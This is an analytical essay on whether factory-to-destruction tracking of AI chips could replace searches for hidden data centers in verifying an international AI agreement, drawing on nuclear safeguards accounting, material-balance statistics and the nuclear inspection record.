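# Whether tracking every AI chip from the factory makes searching for hidden data centers unnecessary

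## AI chips, data centers and the problem of an incomplete declaration

Chip tracking is a proposed way of checking whether countries keep to an international agreement on AI. A verifying body, such as an international agency or another government, would record every AI chip as it left the factory and track it until it was destroyed. Large AI models run on thousands of these chips, so a government training one in secret would need thousands of chips that the record places elsewhere, and their absence from those places would reveal the project. If that is right, inspectors may have little reason to search a country for hidden data centers.

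### AI chips and data centers

An AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models in data centers. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and the chips in Huawei's Ascend series. A large AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, which training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Both training and running a model consist mostly of repeatedly multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip therefore has many small circuits that multiply at the same time, with stacks of fast memory beside them to supply the data. These features make it fairly easy to tell from the processor in a phone. Gaming graphics cards are harder to classify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, excludes consumer hardware from its analysis and leaves open whether it could be used for a violation.

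A large training run needs thousands of chips to finish within weeks or a few months. Take a run of 10^25 operations, which is large but no longer exceptional. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, and a big run might get 40 percent of that in practice. A single chip would then take 10^25 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or nearly 800 years. Ten thousand chips would take 29 days. A thousand would take about nine and a half months, so a smaller site can do the same work if nobody interrupts it.

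Chips differ in speed, so a bare count of them can mislead. Computing capacity is usually measured instead in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI computing, calculates this from each chip's maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that saves time and memory. A chip with two and a half times the H100's peak speed counts as 2.5. The unit doesn't account for other differences, such as memory capacity, so two chips with the same rating can suit different work. World capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

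The chips need a building that can power and cool them. One H100 draws 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, with the rest going to other electronics, cooling and losses in power delivery. At that ratio, a site with 10,000 H100s needs about 14 megawatts, though Koopmanschap and Barten put the figure nearer 10. Almost all of this power ends up as heat, and the chillers and cooling towers that remove it are often the most conspicuous part of a large site.

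Networking is the third thing a data center adds. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging intermediate results, and a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle, so builders have packed the chips close together and joined them with very fast links. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training, which splits one training run across several sites, could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. A hidden data center may therefore be several smaller ones with the same owner.

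The largest declared sites are far bigger than the 14-megawatt site above. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2, a data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100 chips. The leading sites of mid-2024 had the equivalent of about 100,000. Several sites were due to pass one gigawatt in 2026, enough electricity for around a million American homes. Epoch AI put the typical cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At that rate, the 14-megawatt site would cost about $400 million, though the rate may differ for a site that small.

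### Why an agreement would limit computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names two cross-border dangers that support the case for an agreement: advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and humans could lose control of it. A state that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals and still face the danger from their systems. States therefore have reason to limit themselves only if they can check that others do the same. An agreement could, for example, ban training runs above a certain size, require safety tests before wide release, or halt work on a model that has failed such tests.

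Most of these rules concern software, which nobody can count from outside. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold. Frontier AI also needs a great many chips, and few companies have enough. Electricity could also be measured, but as Baker and colleagues observe, it has far broader uses than AI chips do. The board still expects resistance, because even the chips' number and location could reveal other strategic secrets.

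An agreement based on hardware needs a compute threshold, which is the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible and the verifying body must therefore check what the chips are doing. Drafters can state it as total operations, which fits a rule about training runs, or as operations per second, which fits a rule about the size of sites. Total operations equal speed multiplied by time, as the example of the 10^25-operation run shows.

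Proposals differ widely on where to set the threshold. In the four that Koopmanschap and Barten found with explicit figures, the limit on training runs ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest starts monitoring at the capacity of 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. Depending on the threshold, a violation may need an industrial campus or only a back room.

No such treaty is in force. At the latest US-China talks, in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while President Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

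### Declared and undeclared data centers

Verification would begin with a declaration, in which each party reports its AI chips and data centers to the verifying body. A data center that its owner leaves off the list is undeclared. Inspectors would then have two separate tasks, checking that the declared data centers do what their operators report and checking that no undeclared ones exist.

The first task is difficult because an inspector cannot tell by looking at a rack of chips whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Much of the technical literature deals with ways to find out without exposing trade secrets. But inspectors at least know where the site is and which machines it contains. They can install cameras or power meters, and as a last resort someone can switch the site off. For the second task, inspectors have no known site to start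 from.

Baker and colleagues argue that a violator will choose whichever route inspectors watch least well, so inspections of declared sites and searches for hidden data centers are together about as strong as the weaker of the two. If inspectors would catch nine in ten forbidden training runs at declared sites but only two in ten hidden data centers, a sensible violator would build a hidden data center, and the high detection rate at declared sites would add little protection. This rule is approximate because, as Baker and colleagues note, a violator might also combine small violations at declared and hidden sites.

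Checking that a declaration is correct is a different task from checking that it is complete. As nuclear inspectors also use the terms, a declaration is correct if what it lists is accurate and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a landlord owns three apartments and files a tax return that lists two of them, each with the right rent. The return is correct but incomplete. A tax inspector can confirm the two rents by visiting the tenants, but even thorough visits to those apartments won't reveal the third.

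Inspectors verifying an AI agreement could look for a hidden data center in two ways. The first is chip accounting, which means keeping and checking a record of how many AI chips exist, where they are and who holds them. A hidden data center would show up as a discrepancy, a difference between the chips on record and the chips inspectors find. The second is to search the territory for the data centers themselves.

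Searches can be broad-area or directed. In a broad-area search, the verifying body looks across a whole country for undeclared data centers without a lead to any particular place. It might run satellite images through a program that recognizes cooling equipment, or check electricity records for large, steady loads. In a directed search, it looks for a particular site or batch of chips because a discrepancy or a tip points to it. Both can use the same satellites and inspectors, but a broad-area search has to cover more ground and starts with less information.

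### From the design to the data center

Tracking AI chips requires knowing which companies handle them. A designer such as Nvidia designs the chip and usually leaves the manufacturing to others. A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of the main processor, called the logic die, onto each silicon wafer. A memory maker supplies high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacks that sit next to the logic die. A packager then joins dies and memory into a single part, which is the first finished AI chip that anyone could count. A server builder installs the chips in machines, eight per machine in the common H100 design, and the machines go to a data center, whose owner may use them or rent them out.

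Very few firms hold the middle of this supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes the logic wafers and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, from May 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten find no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or quality. Further upstream, only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Design is a little less concentrated, and Epoch AI tracks five main designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

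Counting chips is easier at some of these steps than at others. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies. Most of an advanced fab's output therefore goes into other products, such as phones, and an inspector there would have to sort AI chips from the rest. At the packaging plant, nearly everything is an AI chip. After packaging, the chips spread out through a larger number of server builders and resellers to data centers in many countries.

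### The question in two forms

The claim that chip tracking makes a search unnecessary has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, no search is needed as long as the accounts balance, because if the verifying body tracks every AI chip, any hidden data center would leave a gap in the accounts. In the weak form, inspectors no longer search broad areas, but they still search specific places when a gap in the accounts or a tip gives them a reason to.

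Suppose the accounts place 3,000 chips in a warehouse and inspectors count 2,400. Under the strong form, the owner has to produce the other 600 or be held responsible for a breach, and the verifying body needs no means of searching for them. Under the weak form, inspectors search for the 600, starting with the warehouse's shipping records and staff, and may demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected undeclared site. If inspectors had counted all 3,000, and every other holder's chips had also been in place, nobody would search the rest of the country under either form.

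## The argument that a full chip count makes a search unnecessary

The case for doing without a search consists of four premises and a conclusion.

1. A serious violation requires at least a threshold quantity of AI chips, meaning the smallest number that could carry out a violation the agreement must catch.
2. Every AI chip either came from a fab that inspectors monitor or appears in the opening inventory, the count of chips that already exist when tracking begins.
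3. The verifying body follows each chip from holder to holder until someone destroys it.
4. If a threshold quantity of chips left the places where the accounts put them, inspectors would find a discrepancy.

Therefore, if the accounts balance, no hidden data center large enough for a serious violation exists.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose the threshold quantity is 1,000 chips and the accounts balance, but someone is running a hidden data center big enough for a serious violation. It must contain at least 1,000 AI chips (premise 1). All of them are on record, because they came from a monitored fab or the opening inventory (premise 2), and the record lists a current location for each one (premise 3). That location can't be the hidden data center, which nobody has declared. So at least 1,000 chips are missing from their recorded locations, and inspectors would have found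 a discrepancy (premise 4). But the accounts balance, so the hidden data center can't exist.

This reasoning applies to buildings of any size. If a violator splits the 1,000 chips among fifty basements, each basement is much harder to spot than a large site, but 1,000 chips are still missing from the accounts. However, the quantity in premise 1 has to match the quantity in premise 4. If a violation takes 1,000 chips and inspectors would notice only a loss of 5,000 or more, the accounts can appear to balance while the hidden data center runs.

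Inspectors could never be certain of any of the four premises. If they were 95 percent confident in each, and the doubts were unrelated, the probability that all four hold would be about 81 percent. That leaves a 19 percent chance that balanced accounts don't rule out a hidden data center. The chance that one exists is lower, since the government may never have tried to build one.

Most objections to chip tracking dispute one of the premises. Premise 1 would be false if gaming cards could replace AI chips, and it would hold only for a very small quantity if better algorithms let a few dozen chips do the work of thousands. Premise 2 would be false if owners hid chips before the opening inventory or if an undeclared fab made chips. Smuggling and false buyers cast doubt on premise 3, because the record may list a chip under a company that no longer has it. Accounting errors cast doubt on premise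 4, because inspectors who see small mismatches every year may mistake a real loss for another error.

### Why track chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart give three reasons for tracking AI chips instead of data centers. One is that hidden data centers are hard to detect. They argue that a government willing to spend billions of dollars on a violation could spread its chips over clusters of 5,000. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. Around 500 existing data centers have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. A military could also generate the power itself. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

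Their next reason is that chips are closer than data centers to what an agreement regulates. More than 80 percent of data centers' electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who demanded access to every medium-sized data center would mostly visit sites without AI chips. Some of those sites run classified government networks, and their owners would resist. Their last reason is that fewer than 20 fabs make the chips, which is a manageable number to monitor.

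These are good reasons to prefer tracking, but they don't establish the four premises. The narrow supply chain makes it plausible that inspectors could record every new chip, which is half of premise 2. The difficulty of finding hidden sites supports none of the premises. It makes a search less useful whether or not the accounts are reliable, and it makes a gap in the accounts more serious, because inspectors would struggle to find the missing chips. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that lost or stolen AI chips would be hard to find, since they look like other computers from a distance.

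They come closest to the full argument when they write that if governments can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else, they can rule out covert, dangerous development. But even if governments had accounted for 99 percent of the world's capacity at the start of 2026, the remaining one percent would have been more than 150,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a very large training run.

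Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for data centers would be the "load-bearing" part of verification, except perhaps for sites with more than 50,000 chips. But they still expect agreements to benefit from both monitoring data center construction and tracking chips from production onward.

Baker and colleagues reach a similar ranking by asking which methods could establish on their own that no hidden cluster exists. One is chain of custody, a checked record of every chip's holders and locations. Inspectors would verify the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, and might exempt people who own only a few. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such a registry as feasible in the near term and compares it to accounting for nuclear material. Another method is to build chips or servers that block forbidden work, so a hidden data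 center would be useless to its owner.

Baker and colleagues list satellite images and inspections for undeclared clusters only as supplements, because a violator could evade them even if inspectors used them well. A government might, for example, put a data center underwater. The supplements would still make evasion harder, because few companies have built underwater data centers. The government might have to hire one of these companies, whose employees could reveal the project.

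Some ways of looking for a hidden site are still useful under this ranking. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence among the methods that could settle the question. For example, an intelligence agency could find a secret data center by intercepting messages about it, without a chip count or a satellite image.

### One search at the start

Baker and colleagues call chips that already exist "a challenge" for chain of custody, though they think inspectors could perhaps trace many of them retroactively. Koopmanschap and Barten base much of their analysis on the difference between existing and new chips. They argue that if the verifying body fully controls new chips, it needs to look for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins, because no chips can reach a hidden site afterward. This seems to conflict with their conclusion that the success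 of verification depends on finding hidden capacity.

Both claims can be true. A guard who counts everyone entering and leaving a building needs to search the rooms only once, before the counting starts, to know how many people are inside. But if that search misses someone, even perfect counting at the doors won't reveal the mistake. In the same way, if owners hide chips before the opening inventory, the accounts will balance without those chips because they were never recorded.

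Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners to declare most existing chips, which would narrow the opening search. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is fairly optimistic that the parties could locate a very large share of existing AI chips at the start, which would make it hard for a violator to set some aside. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives more weight to the risk of delay. It urges governments to identify stockpiles now and to steer small buyers toward renting computing power, because chips scattered among many small owners would be much harder to bring together later.

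Inspectors may need to search again even after a successful opening search, because training a given model takes fewer chips as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. An opening search that rules out hidden stocks of 10,000 chips could therefore miss a stock of 1,000, which would be too small for a violation at first but large enough two years later. To search only once, inspectors would have to look for the smallest stock that could allow a violation at any time during the agreement.

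Koopmanschap and Barten's condition is also hard to meet. They assume that the controls on new chips work, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If some new chips escape the controls every year, a search becomes necessary again.

### Detecting the movement and detecting the chips

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests combining two ways to verify that there aren't many AI chips at undeclared sites, rather than relying on chip accounts alone. Inspectors could try to detect every attempt to get chips there, whether a violator underreports a fab's output, builds a secret fab, takes chips from a data center or a shipment, or pretends to have destroyed them. They could also try to detect chips that have already arrived, using satellite images, records of who buys data center equipment, and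 challenge inspections. One method might catch violations that the other misses.

Under the second approach, inspectors would also search declared data centers. A violator might mix extra chips in with the declared ones, put them in a secret room, or move them to another part of the building during an inspection. An inspector who only checks that the listed chips are present could miss the extra ones in all three cases. Baker would therefore have inspectors count the chips in server rooms, look for rooms missing from the declared floor plan, and watch the exits during inspections.

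Nuclear history offers some support for this caution. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, at first focused its inspections on declared facilities. Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of material from an inspected facility, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had plans to do so. But the IAEA repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

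The nuclear counterpart of premise 2 was false. The original inspection agreements didn't cover uranium mines and mills, so the IAEA couldn't assume that all of a country's uranium was in the accounts. A state could leave its declared material alone and start with uranium that nobody had counted.

Tracking might work better for chips than for uranium, because the supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated. But hidden data centers might be harder to find than hidden enrichment plants. Enriching uranium in centrifuges scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

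### Three conclusions about searching

Someone who accepts most of the argument could still draw any of three conclusions about what inspectors should do.

The first, strong form of the claim is that a search is unnecessary as long as the chip accounts balance. This requires near certainty about all four premises.

The weak form of the argument is that inspectors should search only when they have a lead. Giving up broad-area searches makes sense if the chip accounts are good enough that these searches would rarely find anything the accounts had missed. The argument is weakest for chips that were never recorded, because they produce no discrepancy in the accounts, so the lead would have to come from elsewhere, usually from people. Syria, North Korea and Iran all had undeclared nuclear facilities, and according to Baker, the IAEA learned of them mainly or entirely through intelligence agencies.

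The third possible conclusion is that a search is a backup. Inspectors would keep some broad-area search going even while the accounts balance, in case the accounts contain an undetected error. Suppose the accounts would expose 90 percent of hidden data centers and a search would find 30 percent. If their failures are unrelated, the share that escapes both is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the accounts alone. This modest gain depends on the two methods failing for different reasons, which they often would. For example, chips from a secret fab would be missing from the accounts, but a search could still detect the cooling equipment of the data center that uses them.

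The search is a backup in Baker's 2023 scheme and in Scher and Thiergart's recommendation to monitor both chips and construction. Baker and colleagues also keep it as a backup, but expect less from it than from whistleblowers or intelligence agencies. Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to calling the search unnecessary, but only after the initial inventory and only if no new chips escape control. None of the four works supports going without a search from the start.

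### Could other hardware do the work?

Premise 1 assumes that a violator needs AI chips. Gaming cards are the obvious substitute, since they use similar technology and anyone can buy them. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the same peak speed as 33 H100s for 8-bit integer operations. About 290 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could complete a run of 10^24 operations, the lowest limit in current proposals, in 100 days. By Baker and colleagues' ratio, fewer than 900 gaming cards could do the same if they worked as efficiently.

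Gaming cards are harder to train large models on than AI chips because they have less memory and lack the very fast links that join chips in a data center. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years over ordinary home connections if the work were split up in the simplest way. Newer methods avoid most of this delay. Machines can work alone for hundreds of steps before they exchange results, and they can compress the results they send. Developers can also split the model itself, so that no single card has to hold all of it.

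These methods already work on a small scale. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Pluralis, a decentralized training project, ran training for a model with 8 billion parameters on thousands of processors, from high-end machines to gaming cards. That model is about one-eightieth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

The largest internet-based training runs that Epoch AI found used up to 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what the largest models of 2025 took. Their scale was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for the largest models. Even so, Epoch AI thought internet-based runs were unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because the projects behind them would struggle to gather enough computing power. These figures cover every kind of processor, so they are an upper bound on what gaming cards alone have done.

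For an agreement, the comparison with its own limit matters more. The largest internet run that Epoch AI found was within a factor of two of a limit of 10^24 operations, and at the reported growth rate such runs would have passed that limit early in 2026. Epoch AI also considers folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. A network of that size, running at folding@home's peak speed, could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is above some proposed limits but only about 2 percent of the most permissive one, 10^27. Premise 1 is therefore fairly safe for an agreement that targets only the very largest runs, but doubtful for one with a low limit.

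A violator who could get AI chips would still prefer them to gaming cards. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models a developer who trains a large model on many small, unregistered clusters linked by ordinary internet connections. The best hardware for this is often Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a lot of memory for its speed, or the newer GH200. A chip count would cover both, and gaming cards would become attractive only if the count made AI chips hard to get.

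But Rahman's results also show how small the threshold quantity could be. Two clusters of 16 H100s each could complete a run of 10^24 operations within two years. Under a limit that strict, the argument holds only if inspectors would notice the loss of 32 chips.

There is less evidence on the general-purpose processors that run laptops and servers. They have far fewer circuits than AI chips for multiplying large tables of numbers, so they are a poor choice for large training runs. Baker and colleagues mention them only as a borderline case, when one has a powerful AI module built in. Running a finished model is much easier than training one, however, and Scher and Thiergart note that a personal laptop can already run a small model. If an agreement had to prevent people from running a small but dangerous model, premise 1 would be false, and no count of AI chips could rule out a violation.

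The verifying body could respond by tracking gaming cards too, but people keep these cards at home, and Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring them could raise major privacy problems. A search for buildings has an advantage here because a warehouse full of gaming cards needs power and cooling, just as a data center full of H100s does. Cards spread through thousands of homes would escape both the chip count and the search. In that case, Baker and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, because such a large network would probably involve many accomplices.

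## How a material balance shows that something is missing

Premise 4 requires chip accounts exact enough to reveal the loss of a threshold quantity. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with plutonium and use a standard method to calculate how much someone could take before the accounts would show it. The method needs one sum and one statistical test, and both also apply to chips.

### The balance equation

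For accounting purposes, inspectors divide nuclear plants into areas where an operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. The operator keeps a running record and, usually once a year, takes a physical inventory by measuring everything on hand. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the balance for the period between two inventories:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

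Suppose a storage site starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 550 left. If the operator measures only 545, then 5 kilograms are unaccounted for. If the operator measures more than 550, the unaccounted-for amount is negative.

A thief may have taken the missing 5 kilograms, but the discrepancy could also come from dust left inside a pipe, a typing mistake, or a scale that reads slightly low. The equation gives the same result in every case, so inspectors need two more numbers to interpret it.

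The measurement error of the whole balance is written σ (sigma). It combines the errors of every weighing and chemical analysis that goes into the four terms. If an honest operator could repeat the same balance many times, about two-thirds of the results would fall within one sigma of zero and about 95 percent within two.

The other is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Both figures allow for the material that bomb makers would lose during production. The threshold quantity in premise 1 is the equivalent for chips.

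### How much someone could take unnoticed

Inspectors first choose an alarm level, the amount of missing material that will trigger an investigation. If they set it too low, honest plants will often set off the alarm. If the results from honest plants follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, an alarm set at 1.645σ will go off falsely in 5% of their balances.

Now suppose a thief takes an amount L. The results scatter just as widely as before, but around L instead of zero. If L is exactly at the alarm level, half the possible results fall below it, and the thief has an even chance of escaping. To catch the theft 95 percent of the time, inspectors need L to be another 1.645σ higher:

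*smallest reliably detectable loss = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ*

*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) explains that the IAEA once used the same factor of 3.29 to calculate the smallest loss its accounts could detect. The IAEA's glossary now gives 1 percent as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate, because each false alarm has to be investigated. At that rate, the alarm threshold rises to 2.33σ and the smallest reliably detectable loss to about 4σ.

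Lyman argues that nuclear plants should accept more false alarms, just as travelers put up with them at airports because a missed weapon is so much worse. But even if inspectors accepted false alarms in 20 percent of balances where nothing was missing, the detectable loss would fall only from 3.3σ to 2.5σ. To detect much smaller losses, inspectors would have to reduce σ itself.

Losses are hard to detect at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 percent when such a plant closes its balance, a figure based on operating experience up to the 1970s. If the plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that error, sigma, is 80 kilograms. The smallest reliably detectable loss is then 3.29 × 80, or about 260 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT made the same calculation for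 Japan's Rokkasho plant and got 246 kilograms, according to Lyman.

To detect the loss of a single significant quantity, the plant would need a sigma of 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 percent of its yearly output. For a time the IAEA dealt with this gap by holding such plants to a looser goal, based on what their instruments could detect. It later dropped that goal. Some saw the change as a tightening of the standard, but Lyman suggests it may also have hidden an embarrassing number.

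### Why more frequent counts help only partly

The error grows with the amount of plutonium handled, so a plant could reduce the error in each balance by closing it more often. In one week the plant above handles about 154 kilograms. One percent of that is 1.5 kilograms, so inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 5 kilograms, less than a significant quantity. But Lyman points out that emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week. To close the balance weekly, operators have to estimate the plutonium still inside the equipment, which adds more error.

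A thief could also take 1 kilogram a week, well below the weekly limit, and have 52 kilograms by the end of the year. Inspectors can respond by adding up the weekly results. If the errors are random, high and low readings partly cancel, and sigma for the year is 1.5 × √52, or about 11 kilograms. A loss of 52 kilograms would then stand out.

But if a scale always reads 1 percent high, repeating the measurement doesn't reduce the error, which the IAEA calls systematic. Over a year of weekly balances, the error would again add up to 80 kilograms. Chip accounts that add up results from many data centers have the same weakness if the data centers all make the same mistake.

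### What happened at Tokai and THORP

Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai started up in 1977. According to Lyman, the Japanese government disclosed in January 2003 that over the plant's lifetime, operators had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the incoming fuel should have contained. The shortfall was about 25 significant quantities, or nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium that had gone through the plant.

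A few months later the government revised its figures. It attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 to radioactive decay, which had turned some of the plutonium into americium. The other 59 kilograms, more than seven significant quantities, remained unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the explained amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste is hard to measure. Nobody showed that any plutonium had been stolen, but the accounts alone couldn't rule out theft, even after 25 years.

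At THORP, a British reprocessing plant, the accounts revealed a real loss. A pipe began leaking in 2004, and liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium collected inside the plant. The safety instruments failed to reveal the leak. In March 2005, eight months after it began, the staff who kept the plutonium accounts noticed the first sign of it when the amounts arriving no longer matched the amounts expected.

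Lyman, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, is a critic of these plants, but the Tokai totals come from the Japanese government. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) reports a similar finding about timely detection. But the IAEA uses seals and cameras as well as accounts, so a thief who took less than the measurement error would still have to get the plutonium out of the building undetected.

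### Chips can be counted one by one

All of these errors come from measuring bulk material, such as liquids and powders that the plant mixes, divides and dissolves. Much nuclear material comes in separate items instead. At most reactors, for example, the fuel stays in sealed assemblies, so inspectors can count them, check their identification numbers and confirm that nobody has opened them. According to the IAEA, the material unaccounted for should be zero for items, and any other result indicates a problem.

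AI chips are discrete items. A finished chip doesn't evaporate or stick to a pipe, and nobody can remove 1 percent of it and leave the rest working. A count can still be wrong, for instance because someone enters a wrong serial number or throws away a broken chip without reporting it, but inspectors can correct these mistakes in the records.

The main advantage of counting chips is that inspectors can tell which ones are missing and who last had them. When a plutonium plant is 5 kilograms short, inspectors have no particular 5 kilograms to trace. But if a data center is five chips short, and inspectors find three in a repair shop and proof that the owner destroyed the other two, the discrepancy disappears. For chips, sigma is therefore the remaining uncertainty about how many are missing for innocent reasons, which inspectors can reduce by investigating further.

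Inspectors don't even have to count every chip. The IAEA has a formula for the number of items to check at random:

*n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))*

Here N is the number of items on record, D is the threshold quantity (the number that would have to be missing for a serious loss), and β is the chance inspectors are willing to accept of missing the theft. For a country with a million chips, a threshold quantity of 1,000 and a β of 5 percent, the formula gives a sample of about 3,000 chips. If 1,000 are gone, a random check of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. For a threshold quantity of 100, inspectors would have to check about 30,000.

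The formula assumes that inspectors can recognize when a chip is missing and that a missing chip is evidence of diversion. Suppose that 1,000 of the million chips are already missing for innocent reasons. An honest country would then have about three missing chips in the sample, and a country that had also diverted 1,000 would have about six. The honest country would often have six by chance, so inspectors couldn't tell the two countries apart without tracing each missing chip.

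A violator who can't blame missing chips on measurement error can try to conceal their absence in other ways. The IAEA warns of falsified records, dummy items, and items that a state borrows from another site for an inspection. With chips, this could mean empty casings in a server rack, or servers trucked in the night before inspectors arrive. Inspectors would have to check each chip's identity and, where borrowing is possible, visit several sites at the same time.

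### A balance of zero can still be wrong

The advantage of items stops at the edge of the records. Suppose a company owns 11,000 chips but declares only 10,000 in the opening inventory. Over the next year it openly buys 2,000 and scraps 500. Inspectors come and count 11,500:

*10,000 + 2,000 − 500 − 11,500 = 0*

The balance is perfect, and the company still has 1,000 chips in a hidden data center.

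Chips from an undeclared fab would have the same effect, because they never appear among the additions. A false removal would too, because if the company reports destroying 500 chips but keeps them, the records no longer include those chips in the expected stock.

The IAEA learned this from undeclared nuclear programs such as Iraq's. In 1993 it began developing ways to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 this work led to a new model agreement that gave inspectors wider powers. The IAEA now treats detecting undeclared material anywhere in a country as a separate objective from detecting theft at declared sites. To conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it has to evaluate everything it knows about the country, including information from outside the accounts.

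### How exact chip accounts would have to be

To detect the loss of a threshold quantity of recorded chips with 95 percent probability and a 5 percent false alarm rate, inspectors need sigma to be at most the threshold quantity divided by 3.29. How demanding this is depends on how many chips there are.

Koopmanschap and Barten use an Epoch AI figure of 20.2 million for the world stock at the end of 2025. They call these chips, but the unit is H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

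| Threshold quantity (H100-equivalents) | Largest sigma allowed (H100-equivalents) | Share of a stock of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30,400 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 3,040 | 0.015% |
| 1,000 | 304 | 0.0015% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.00015% |

Even the first row requires a smaller uncertainty than the 0.2 percent that the IAEA expects of uranium enrichment plants, the most exact of the bulk plants it lists. The third row allows an uncertainty of at most about one part in 66,000. Nobody could weigh plutonium that precisely in a working plant. Inspectors could in principle count chips that precisely, because they can trace missing ones individually, but they would have to resolve nearly every discrepancy.

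Public estimates of the stock are much less exact than this. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for chip sales span about a factor of two. Epoch AI estimates additions but makes no explicit allowance for removals, because it doesn't count how many chips are retired. Its *AI Chip Owners* also leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China. Such estimates are good enough to follow the market, but an opening inventory would have to come from owners' records and physical counts.

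Inspectors would also have to count each type of chip separately and then convert the counts to H100-equivalents, because chips differ in computing power. Epoch AI rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100-equivalents, for example, so a violator who needs 1,000 H100-equivalents has to take only about 435 TPUv7s. If inspectors only added up chips, someone could replace new chips with the same number of old ones without changing the total.

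The stock has also grown since the end of 2025. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 of the largest AI data centers had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 percent of the world's deployed capacity. That implies a total of about 44 million, though the true figure may be lower because the 12 million includes sites still under construction. Growth rates also point to a large increase, with capacity growing 2.6-fold in one year according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) and about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson).

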